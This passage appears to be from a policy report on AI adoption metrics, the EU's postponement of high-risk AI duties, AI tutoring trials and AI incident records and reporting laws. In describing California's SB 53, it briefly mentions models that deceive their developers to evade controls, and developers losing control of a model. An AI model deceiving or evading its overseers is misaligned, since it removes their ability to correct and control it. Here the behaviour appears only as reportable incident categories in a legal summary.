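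Some of the safeguards that Machen and colleagues recommended would also suit AI indices, especially those whose publishers advise governments. These safeguards include commissioning regular outside audits, keeping ranks confidential until publication, and releasing the underlying data so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

The Uzbek case shows that a government can make an AI ranking a goal and organise work around it, but not how much of that work the ranking caused. The 2025 overhaul of the Oxford Insights index would allow a better test. Researchers could list the policies that began to earn points that year and similar policies that still earned none, then compare how quickly governments adopted each kind before and after the change. If only the newly scored policies spread faster, the index would be the likely cause. Repeating the comparison with budgets, inspections and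 complaints handled would show whether the policies had effects beyond improving the score.

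## Do adoption measures reward deployment at the expense of safety?

An adoption rate rises by the same amount whether a newly installed tool is well tested or faulty, so adoption measures do reward deployment regardless of safety. The stronger claim, that they lead governments to neglect safety, depends on four premises:

1. Scores and targets give weight to diffusion.
2. Governments respond to scores and targets.
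3. Safety work slows diffusion as those scores and targets measure it.
4. Nothing else offsets the resulting pressure.

Diffusion and capacity make up most of the Oxford Insights and AGILE scores. Some governments do respond to scores, as shown by the reforms they designed to improve their Doing Business ranking, although nobody has measured how much AI rankings change policy. The concern that adoption measures harm safety also rests on two assumptions that need more testing. The first is that safety work slows adoption. If it doesn't, a government could pursue both. The second is that laws, courts and voters don't push back hard enough to prevent most of the damage from the pressure to raise scores.

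### What testing does to an adoption rate

Some safety work, such as withdrawing a faulty tool, directly lowers adoption. Testing has a subtler effect, because how much it seems to lower adoption depends on when adoption is measured.

Suppose a ministry can install an AI tool in 10 of its 200 hospitals every month. If it starts in January, 120 hospitals have the tool by the end of the year. If it spends the first six months testing, only 60 do, and an annual report shows half the adoption. By the end of the second year, the tool is in all 200 hospitals without the testing period and in 180 with it, and three months later there is no difference. If the tests also caught a fault that would have made hospitals abandon the tool, the slower programme could end up with more hospitals using it. Yearly rankings and short deadlines, such as China's 2027 target, therefore exaggerate how much testing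 reduces adoption.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. In July 2026, before most of these duties had begun to apply, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

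The official reasons are that technical standards and guidance were late, member states were slow to set up their supervisory authorities, and applying the duties anyway would have raised costs too much. Standards matter because they spell out how to comply, and a company that follows the official ones is legally presumed to have met the law.

The delay in the standards began long before the Omnibus. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to start. In October 2025 the two standards bodies adopted emergency measures, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They still aimed only for the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development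 of Standards* (2025). If they met that date, companies would have about eleven months to apply the standards before December 2027, which does not seem excessive for a system that needs new documentation and testing.

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the member states settled on fixed dates instead.

Speed and cost also figured in the decision. In its memorandum on the proposal, the European Commission warned that delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities could raise compliance costs and slow innovation. It also said the proposal supported its policy of promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. It did no impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical,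 and gave legislators no comparable estimate of the harm that the postponed duties might have prevented.

Critics see a retreat under pressure from industry. Nine rights groups, in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), argue that the EU should have addressed the problem with guidance and better-funded authorities instead of reopening the law. They attribute a separate change, which moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, to intense lobbying by industry and the German government. ECNL, one of the nine, describes the process in *AI Omnibus* as an apparent attempt to appease the private sector. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay and wanted bolder changes, while the consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation to benefit big technology companies. None of this contradicts the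 official account, since companies can welcome a delay even if the standards really are late.

The critics' most specific objection concerns systems already on sale. Under the Act's grace period, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties start can largely avoid them unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council made clear that one unit is enough to qualify. A company that sells a single copy of its CV-screening system on 1 December 2027 may go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties, whereas a competitor that launches two days later must comply from its first sale. The grace period therefore rewards early deployment much more directly than a place in an index does, and EDRi argues that it encourages companies to launch early. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private employers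 and banks have no such deadline.

The Omnibus is mixed evidence for the four-premise argument. It shows that legislators will postpone safeguards when they expect them to be costly and to slow innovation. It cannot show that the safeguards would have slowed adoption, because they never took effect. AI use among EU firms grew quickly in 2025 while the Act's bans on a few practices were in force, but those bans affect far fewer companies than the high-risk duties would. The official reasons for the delay do not include a low adoption rate or the EU's 75 percent target. Concern about competitiveness could have led to the same delay even if nobody had measured adoption.

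### Do safeguards make people more willing to use AI?

Many governments deny that there is a trade-off between adoption and safety. They argue, as British ministers did in their letters to regulators, that safeguards build trust and that trust leads to more use.

Some evidence suggests that concerns about trust and risk can slow adoption. *Some frontline professionals reluctant to use AI tools, research finds* (Allott, 2025) describes a review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, of more than 30 of its reports and publications on AI in public services. The institute warned that a lack of trust could hold back the use of AI tools. Brookings (2026), in a background paper for a meeting of officials and experts, notes that firms often hesitate to expand their use of AI where a mistake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. Shared rules might help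 by sparing each buyer the work of vetting each seller. For example, a hospital could rely on a recognised certificate instead of employing its own team of AI auditors.

But Brookings also concludes that evidence that governance increases adoption is limited, and that most support for the idea is conceptual. British firms report other obstacles that safety rules would do little to remove, including cost, a lack of skills and difficulty finding a use for AI.

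Comparisons between countries do not help the trust argument either. Zeng and colleagues found that trust in AI tends to be lower in richer countries, yet a Microsoft report cited by Brookings shows that people there use AI substantially more. Wealth, internet access and office jobs probably explain most of that gap, so more trust might still raise use within a country. To test this, researchers would need to follow similar organisations with and without a safeguard over time, and such studies are scarce.

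The claim that safety work slows measured adoption is therefore well founded in the short term, especially for withdrawals and testing. It is unknown whether the claim still holds after several years.

### What offsets the pressure

Some safeguards do offset the pressure to deploy AI. British regulators still have statutory duties to protect the public, and American agencies must test high-impact systems before using them. Even the Omnibus, which critics regard as a surrender, contains examples of resistance to that pressure.

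Companies that sell AI for high-risk areas but decide that their own system is not high-risk must enter it in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement. Rights groups campaigned against the deletion, and the requirement survived, although EDRi objects that companies will no longer have to publish their reasons for deciding that the system is not high-risk or the countries where they sell it. The duty on some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights also survived. The European Parliament and Council added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation.

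The EU acted quickly to ban AI-generated fake nude images but postponed rules on harms such as biased hiring by 16 months. One difference is how visible the harm is. A woman whose colleague has made a fake nude image of her knows she has been wronged, and newspapers can report it, whereas a man rejected by a biased hiring system usually doesn't know that this has happened. One law is thin evidence for a pattern, and there were other reasons for the delay, since a ban needs fewer technical standards than a testing regime. Still, it suggests a more defensible version of the premise, in which public pressure does offset the push for adoption, but least where harm is hard to see. Better records of harm would help that pressure reach the less visible harms too.

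### The case for counting adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known argument that governments should care about diffusion. Brookings summarises two accounts of how technology makes a country powerful. In the first, a country gains power by monopolising innovation in a new, fast-growing industry. In the second, which Ding favours for technologies with uses across the whole economy, it gains power by spreading the technology widely, which raises productivity in many industries.

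Ding gives two historical examples in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this to the country's wide use of machine tools and its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan later took the lead in consumer electronics and some computer chips but did not overtake the United States, which was better at putting computers to work across its economy.

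If AI follows this pattern, a government that wants its people to prosper should measure how many firms, schools and clinics can use AI well, rather than count famous laboratories or advanced models. Poorer countries have the most to gain from this approach, because most of them will never build an advanced model but could benefit from using one.

A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which Brookings cites, found that around 70 percent of firms used AI but about 90 percent had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On Ding's account, this is to be expected in the early years of a technology like AI, because firms need time to train staff and reorganise their work.

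Ding's argument gives less support to the adoption figures that governments publish. Productivity depends on how many firms have AI and on how deeply it changes the way they work. The executives in the survey used AI themselves for only about an hour and a half a week. The share of people who have ever tried a chatbot measures almost nothing about depth. And if the gains arrive over decades, spending a few months testing a system for hiring or medical diagnosis should reduce a country's gains very little.

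Delay harms the people who could have benefited in the meantime, as in the earlier example of a stroke tool that waits too long for approval. Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a real case with unusually good evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice. In the other group, AI rated the risk in each scan, determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

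Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and that healthy women were no more likely to receive a false alarm. It also cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent. A health service short of radiologists would lose these valuable benefits if it declined to use such a system.

The size of the benefit to patients is less certain. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which tend to be more aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and the result met that standard. The published percentages imply that screening found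 about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the following two years. Many of the other 65 cancers found with AI would probably have surfaced at a later screening, so finding them early may have helped, but some might never have made the woman ill.

The trial is also the best example of testing that leads to adoption. Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, and Lund University expects more to follow. A health ministry has good reason to track how many regions use the system, just as it tracks vaccination rates, because researchers have already tested whether it works. That reason doesn't apply to AI products that nobody has tested in this way.

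### AI tutors and the limits of counting users

A count of AI users does not measure how AI affects them, and studies of AI tutors show how much those effects can vary. Several randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors with students, and an adoption survey would have counted all the schools and universities involved as users of AI. The gains in learning ranged from slight to substantial, and an earlier experiment had found a loss.

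In Sierra Leone, Google and a partner organisation tested a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used it in two of their four weekly lessons, with students working in pairs at a shared device. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that scores in these classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, with a wide margin of error (0.03 to 0.49). A gain of 0.26 is enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google makes the product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and score the tests.

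Stronger students gained more. Google estimates that the benefit shrinks by about 0.2 for each standard deviation a student starts behind, so students well below average gained little. Google also stresses that teachers planned and led the lessons and were as essential as the software.

The results in Tennessee were much weaker. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools over two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on the Khan Academy website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available beside each exercise. Ninety-six percent of them sent the tutor at least one message, but the typical student ignored it on two-thirds of practice days and contacted it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year,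 about what earlier research would predict for the same website without AI.

An official could truthfully report 96 percent adoption in Tennessee, far above the 69 percent of students in Sierra Leone who used the tutor for the intended 12 hours. The percentages measure different things, and the Tennessee programme had the smaller effect. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers to cite another number from the study, a gain of 0.14. This is the estimated effect for students who participate actively for a full year. That is worth knowing, but a school deciding whether to buy the programme should expect the lower average effect.

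The gain was larger when university instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Scores on mostly supervised, handwritten exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations more than in the control classes, according to *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). The margin of error is again wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

The earlier experiment, with about a thousand high-school students, shows that an AI tutor can also set students back. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on practice problems while they had its help, then 17 percent lower than other students in an exam without it. Presumably they had relied on the chatbot instead of working through the problems themselves. A version that gave hints in place of solutions raised practice scores even more,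 and students who used it showed no detectable loss in the exam. Use was high and practice scores improved with both versions, so a school that tracked only those two measures could not have seen that one of them was harming learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes mixed results from guided use, which raised test scores by 0.86 standard deviations in one trial and made no clear difference in another.

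An adoption figure does not always show that people used the tool. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports on two trials with American primary schools in which some pupils had set time for an AI reading programme but no human helper. Nearly half of these pupils never opened the programme, and the rest averaged between two and five minutes a week. A ministry that counted licences or participating schools would have recorded full coverage.

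### Time saved in public services

Besides counting users, governments often estimate how much time or money AI saves. This is closer to measuring an outcome, but the estimates are often poor. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing on claims about AI and productivity in British public services. Parker (2026) sets out the findings for the institute in *Measuring up* and points out that estimates of savings, some as high as £45 billion a year, have informed the government's spending decisions.

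The researchers found that studies rarely measure whether time savings lead to public benefits, such as better services or fairer access. Few include the technology's full lifetime cost, and few include a follow-up after the pilot to test whether the gains lasted. AI companies shape much of the research, and headlines focus on the favourable numbers.

In some studies, staff estimate how much time AI has saved them but cannot answer that a task took longer. Suppose AI saves 50 employees an hour each and slows another 50 down by an hour each, so the true average saving is zero. If the second group can only tick "no time saved", the survey will show an average saving of half an hour per person, and a department of 10,000 people will appear to gain 5,000 hours.

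Even when AI does save time, the results can disappoint, depending on how that time is used. Parker describes research with social workers who used AI to transcribe their meetings. They thought it could give them more time with families, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Higher caseloads would look like higher productivity, but they might also exhaust staff, lead to more resignations and leave less time to check the transcripts for errors. An error in a child's file could have serious consequences.

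The institute advises reporting ranges instead of single figures, checking what staff say about their time against observation, and tracking error rates, service quality and equal access alongside savings. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, quotes the briefing's warning that a single estimate can contribute to decisions "to spend billions" and "lock in technology choices for years to come". An error rate takes longer to collect than a count of users. For the social workers, measuring it would mean comparing a sample of AI transcripts with the recordings, then repeating the comparison after caseloads had gone up.

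## What do AI incident records capture, and what do they miss?

AI incident records mostly capture harm that someone noticed, linked to AI and made public. The two main public records are the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which software compiles from news reports, and the AI Incident Database, an independent catalogue whose editors review each case. If an AI transcript puts a false statement in a child's file, neither record is likely to include it unless a social worker spots the error and a journalist, court or campaigner publicises it. Laws in the EU, California and New York also require some AI companies to report incidents to the authorities. These reports could reveal harm that never makes the news, but several of the duties are narrow or have yet to start.

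### From a news story to an OECD record

The OECD's monitor begins with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps that follow:

1. The monitor retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 of these a day.
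2. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant, using a summary of each. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article in the event in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If the summary suggested an incident but two of the three articles describe only a possible harm, the event becomes a hazard.
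4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It draws on three articles from high-ranking outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the monitor adds a new record.

This process is fast and works in many languages, but it lets in events that a careful editor would probably reject. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as an incident a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The same record also covered a real cyberattack on the Canadian government, and that attack appears to have its own record too.

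Six of the first 17 records for that day are hazards, and all six concern warnings, forecasts or plans. They include Nvidia and SpaceX's plan to put a data centre in orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that advanced AI could wipe out much of the value of property and gold. A count of near misses can show where the next accident is likely to happen, but a count that includes forecasts like these partly measures how much people worry about AI.

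One event can also become two records. The monitor collects articles about an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A death in March that leads to a lawsuit in October could therefore count twice.

### What the editors accept

People submit published sources, such as news articles, court filings or regulators' notices, to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether each one describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, actual harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. The AI must also have helped to cause the harm. To test this, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

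In the guide's examples, an event counts as a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. A chatbot's wrong answer doesn't count if nobody relied on it.

Editors then search for an existing record of the same event. If they find one, they add the later article or lawsuit to it instead of creating a new record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) puts the collection at over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, so counting each report separately would make the total about four times as large.

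The database records allegations without ruling on whether they are true. It also cannot count harm that shows up only in statistics. Suppose researchers find that a hiring system wrongly rejected 2,000 women, but they can't say which women. Because the study identifies no particular cases, editors following the guide would file it as an "issue", a separate category for risks and patterns. The study would not add to the incident count, though a lawsuit by one rejected applicant might.

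The total also gives every incident the same weight, since each adds one to the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the records that the database added from May to July 2026. In one, a system reportedly skipped or misread graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona. In another, the chat service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. In a third, Google's earthquake alerts reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in 2023.

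### Why the totals differ

The OECD's monitor finds far more incidents than the AI Incident Database does.

| Record | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 incidents |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Six months to January 2026 | 326 incidents a month on average |
| OECD monitor | January 2026 | 435 incidents, the highest month up to then |
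| OECD monitor | 10 November to 1 December 2026 | About 600 incidents and hazards |

At the average rate in the table, the OECD recorded as many incidents in five weeks as the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025. Stanford's 2026 AI Index takes its annual figures from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a third count. Stanford HAI prefers the database because its records are more reliable, but notes that human review is slow and that the collection leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's software covers more news in more languages and applies a looser test for what counts as an incident.

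The last row of the table includes hazards, so it isn't comparable with the rows above it. It comes from the monitor's running total, which the OECD put at about 18,935 on 10 November and about 19,533 three weeks later, an increase of roughly 28 records a day. The OECD's description of its method gives two daily averages, about 10 and about 30, and the increase is consistent with the second.

Neither source's growth shows how fast harm is growing. The AI Incident Database added 108 records from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton), 109 in the next three months (AI Incident Database, 2026), and 148 from May to July. The nine-month total of 365 is more than the total for 2025, but many of the new records describe earlier events. Of the first 122 in the May to July batch, only 41 have an incident date in those three months, and one dates from 2020. Editors also keep adding incidents to earlier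 years, so the 2025 figure will probably rise.

The database's contents also depend on what its editors choose to look for. At least 15 of the 148 records from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton says that fake videos around an election there led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a sign of how often harm occurs. Kosovo probably hasn't had an unusual amount of AI fakery, and a similar search in dozens of other countries might find as much.

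Changes in news coverage affect both records. TIME reports that the rise in incidents partly reflects more media attention. The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, although their number has risen. The falling share could mean that AI is becoming safer, or only that newspapers now print many more stories about AI companies' profits. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) therefore describes shifts in coverage between 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older records, which further complicates the picture.

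Harm from AI has probably increased, since many more people use it and criminals have adopted it for fraud. These counts can't measure how much it has increased, and finding out whether each use has become riskier would also require data on how much AI is used.

### The OECD's common form

In February 2025 the OECD published a common form for reporting AI incidents. Perset and colleagues compiled 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including the monitor and the AI Incident Database, and chose 29 for the form. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 cover details that the ten leave out.

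Only seven questions are mandatory. They cover the incident's title, a description, the AI system's role, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the type of harm, and its severity. The severity scale has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster.

The most useful question for measuring severity is optional. It covers the number of deaths, injuries and people affected, the economic losses and any compensation. Another optional question covers how widely the system is used, from a pilot project to several countries, which helps in judging how many more people it could hurt.

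The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with the example of a woman who gave €830,000 to scammers posing as the actor Brad Pitt. A valid report could class her case as an incident with economic harm but omit the amount, so it might look the same as a report of a €50 scam. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are also optional. A report missing either the date or the country can't go into any national annual total.

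Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory part short to make reporting easier. This makes sense for a form open to the public, since a victim may not know which system was involved. But an authority that collects reports from companies can require more answers. If it wants to track harm, it should at least require the date, the country and the number of people harmed.

No government is obliged to use the form, and Perset and colleagues only encourage national authorities to test it. The OECD uses some of its categories to label news stories in the monitor, but is still developing a way for people to submit reports. The clearest official interest, though short of adoption, comes from the EU, whose draft guidance on serious incidents emphasises the intention to align with the OECD's monitor and form, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Japan's AI Safety Institute may also contribute to the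 OECD's reporting, though that would not amount to adopting the form.

### Seven choices in a reporting system

AI companies see complaints, internal logs and failures that journalists don't, which is the main reason to require reports from them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries where accidents can be deadly, such as aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They identified seven design choices for any incident reporting system. The table shows these choices for the AI Incident Database and the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

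| Design choice | AI Incident Database | EU duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from past failures | Learning and accountability |
| Who sends and receives reports | Anyone sends them; editors receive them | Companies send them; authorities receive them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and security | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Harm and near misses | Serious harm |
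| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Editors record who submitted the report | The authority knows which company reported |
| What happens next | Editors publish a record | The authority can investigate or act |

The policy goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less willing to describe their mistakes. They suggest separate systems for the two goals. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists both early risk detection and accountability among the aims of a single reporting duty. The Commission has tried to reduce this conflict by stating in its template for the most powerful models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting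 under the EU AI Act* explains.

The other large difference concerns near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The company in the earlier hospital example would therefore not have to report the heart attack case that the nurse caught in time, and the authority might not learn of the fault until a patient died.

### Who has to report, and when

Four legal duties now exist in the EU and two American states, though not all of them apply yet.

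| Duty | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | At most 15 days, and less for deaths and infrastructure failures | Probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Already applies |
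| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | The state government | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU has the broadest definition. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

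- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third item could cover a hiring system that discriminates, even if nobody suffers physical harm.

Articles from before July 2026 give outdated start dates for the EU duties. Latham & Watkins, for example, expected the guidance on high-risk reporting to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed most high-risk obligations to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

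It is less clear when the reporting duty itself starts. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, and the reporting duty, Article 73, is in a later chapter. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so companies probably won't have to report until the new dates either.

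The Act's grace period for systems already on sale may also cover reporting. If it does, the EU's first figures will leave out many of the systems in use, and the total could rise for years simply because newer products replace exempt ones.

National Law Review confirms that the amendment did not delay the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The duty applies to providers of the largest models, which can serve many purposes and could cause widespread harm if they fail. The Commission published a reporting template for these providers in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

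Even when all the duties apply, no single office will hold a complete EU record. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will receive the reports when the same company makes both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it. National authorities will handle most other cases. Financial companies already report major technical failures under a separate law. A&O Shearman notes that they will have to file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. Anyone calculating an EU total would have to combine these records and remove duplicates.

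California's law, SB 53, covers far fewer kinds of harm. Its critical safety incidents can include a death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or after its developer loses control of it. They can also include harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model using deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A deepfake scam or a wrongful arrest after a false face match would not normally qualify. The deadlines and the start date for New York in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York gives companies much less time to report than California, which suits emergencies, but a company will often know little about the cause after 72 hours.

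These two laws deal with rare disasters, so we could learn very little about everyday harm from a year with no reports. Wei and Heim note that a 2023 Chinese regulation requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government. A count of these reports would mix harm to people with speech that the state forbids.

Official totals are not yet available. New York's reporting duty has not taken effect, and the EU's duty for high-risk systems probably hasn't either. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised annual summary from January 2027, which may give the public its first official figures.

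### How much goes unrecorded

Most AI incidents probably never reach the press or an academic journal, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, which does not estimate how many are missing.

Researchers in other fields have estimated what share of incidents get reported. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91 percent reached the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. AI has nothing similar, and some AI harms, such as biased decisions, are harder to notice than a bird strike.

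Comparing two lists of incidents is one way to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose a news database contains 300 incidents and a regulator's list contains 200, with 40 on both. The database then contains 20 percent of the regulator's incidents. If it also contains 20 percent of all incidents, the total would be 300 ÷ 0.2 = 1,500. The two lists together contain 460 different incidents, so 1,040 would be missing from both.

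This method works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both rely heavily on press reports, so a widely reported incident is likely to be in both. This would make the overlap too large and the estimate of missing incidents too small. Harm that the press never reported would not affect the estimate.

A survey of companies offers a rough check on these records. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents, using the OECD's definition, and 8 percent of organisations reported at least one in 2025. The share was the same in 2024, but among those organisations, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. If the 8 percent held for a country with 10,000 such organisations, 800 would have had an incident, more than twice the number of incidents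 that the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide for 2025. The respondents may not represent companies in general, and many of their incidents may have been minor. Leaders may also not know about incidents in their organisations, or may prefer not to mention them.

Unrecorded incidents also differ in kind from recorded ones. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reports are likely to be overrepresented. They expect to miss more of the harm that happens inside private organisations, affects marginalised groups or looks like ordinary administration. The categories in the May to July batch are consistent with this. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of the 148 records and political influence for 25, while jobs, pricing and profiling account for 5. Differences in detection may partly explain this gap, because fraud victims usually find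 out that someone has wronged them, unlike rejected job applicants. Fraudsters may also do more damage than hiring software.

Some hidden cases emerge years later. One record from that batch concerns a woman whom Maryland police allegedly arrested by mistake in 2021 after relying on a face recognition lead. For about five years, anyone using the database to count false arrests in 2021 would have missed her case.

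The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to its monitor, which should bring in more cases of this kind. Company reports could supply the independent second list that the estimate above requires. To match the lists, though, researchers would need the date, place and system for each incident. An anonymised annual summary like California's would not include those details.

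## Which AI harms can be measured as rates?

A harm rate needs a denominator, which incident records don't supply. For self-driving cars, the denominator is miles driven. For chatbots, researchers can create one by testing a set number of answers. In hiring, medicine and fraud, the opportunities for harm are hard to define, let alone count.

### When reports rise and risk falls

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the missing denominator "the single most important unsolved measurement challenge" in the field. Reports of AI harm can rise because AI fails more often, because people report more of its failures, or because they use it more.

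Nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers don't have to disclose when it screens a candidate. Adoption rates don't provide that number. Santoro, a professor of management, cites an estimate that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that figure counts employers rather than the individual decisions in which discrimination happens.

Suppose people in one country consult AI tools about their health 10 million times one year and 30 million times the next, while reports of harm rise from 100 to 180. Suppose also that a new hotline doubles the share of incidents that people report.

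| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | +200% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Share of incidents that people report | 20% | 40% | Doubled |
| Actual incidents | 500 | 450 | −10% |
| Actual incidents per million uses | 50 | 15 | −70% |

A health minister who saw only the number of reports would think that harm had risen by 80 percent, and might restrict the tools. The reported rate suggests that each use has become safer, assuming people still report about the same share of incidents. They now report a larger share, so the real improvement is greater, from 50 incidents per million uses to 15. To plan treatment or compensation, the minister needs the actual number of incidents, which has fallen only slightly because people use the tools three times as much.

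If the share of incidents reported had instead halved to 10 percent, the same 180 reports would mean 1,800 incidents, or 60 per million uses. Each use would then have become more dangerous, although the numbers of reports and uses were the same. The minister therefore needs an estimate of how many incidents go unreported as well as a count of uses.

### Three denominators for one hospital

Santoro considers health care the hardest case, and describes three possible denominators for AI in hospitals:

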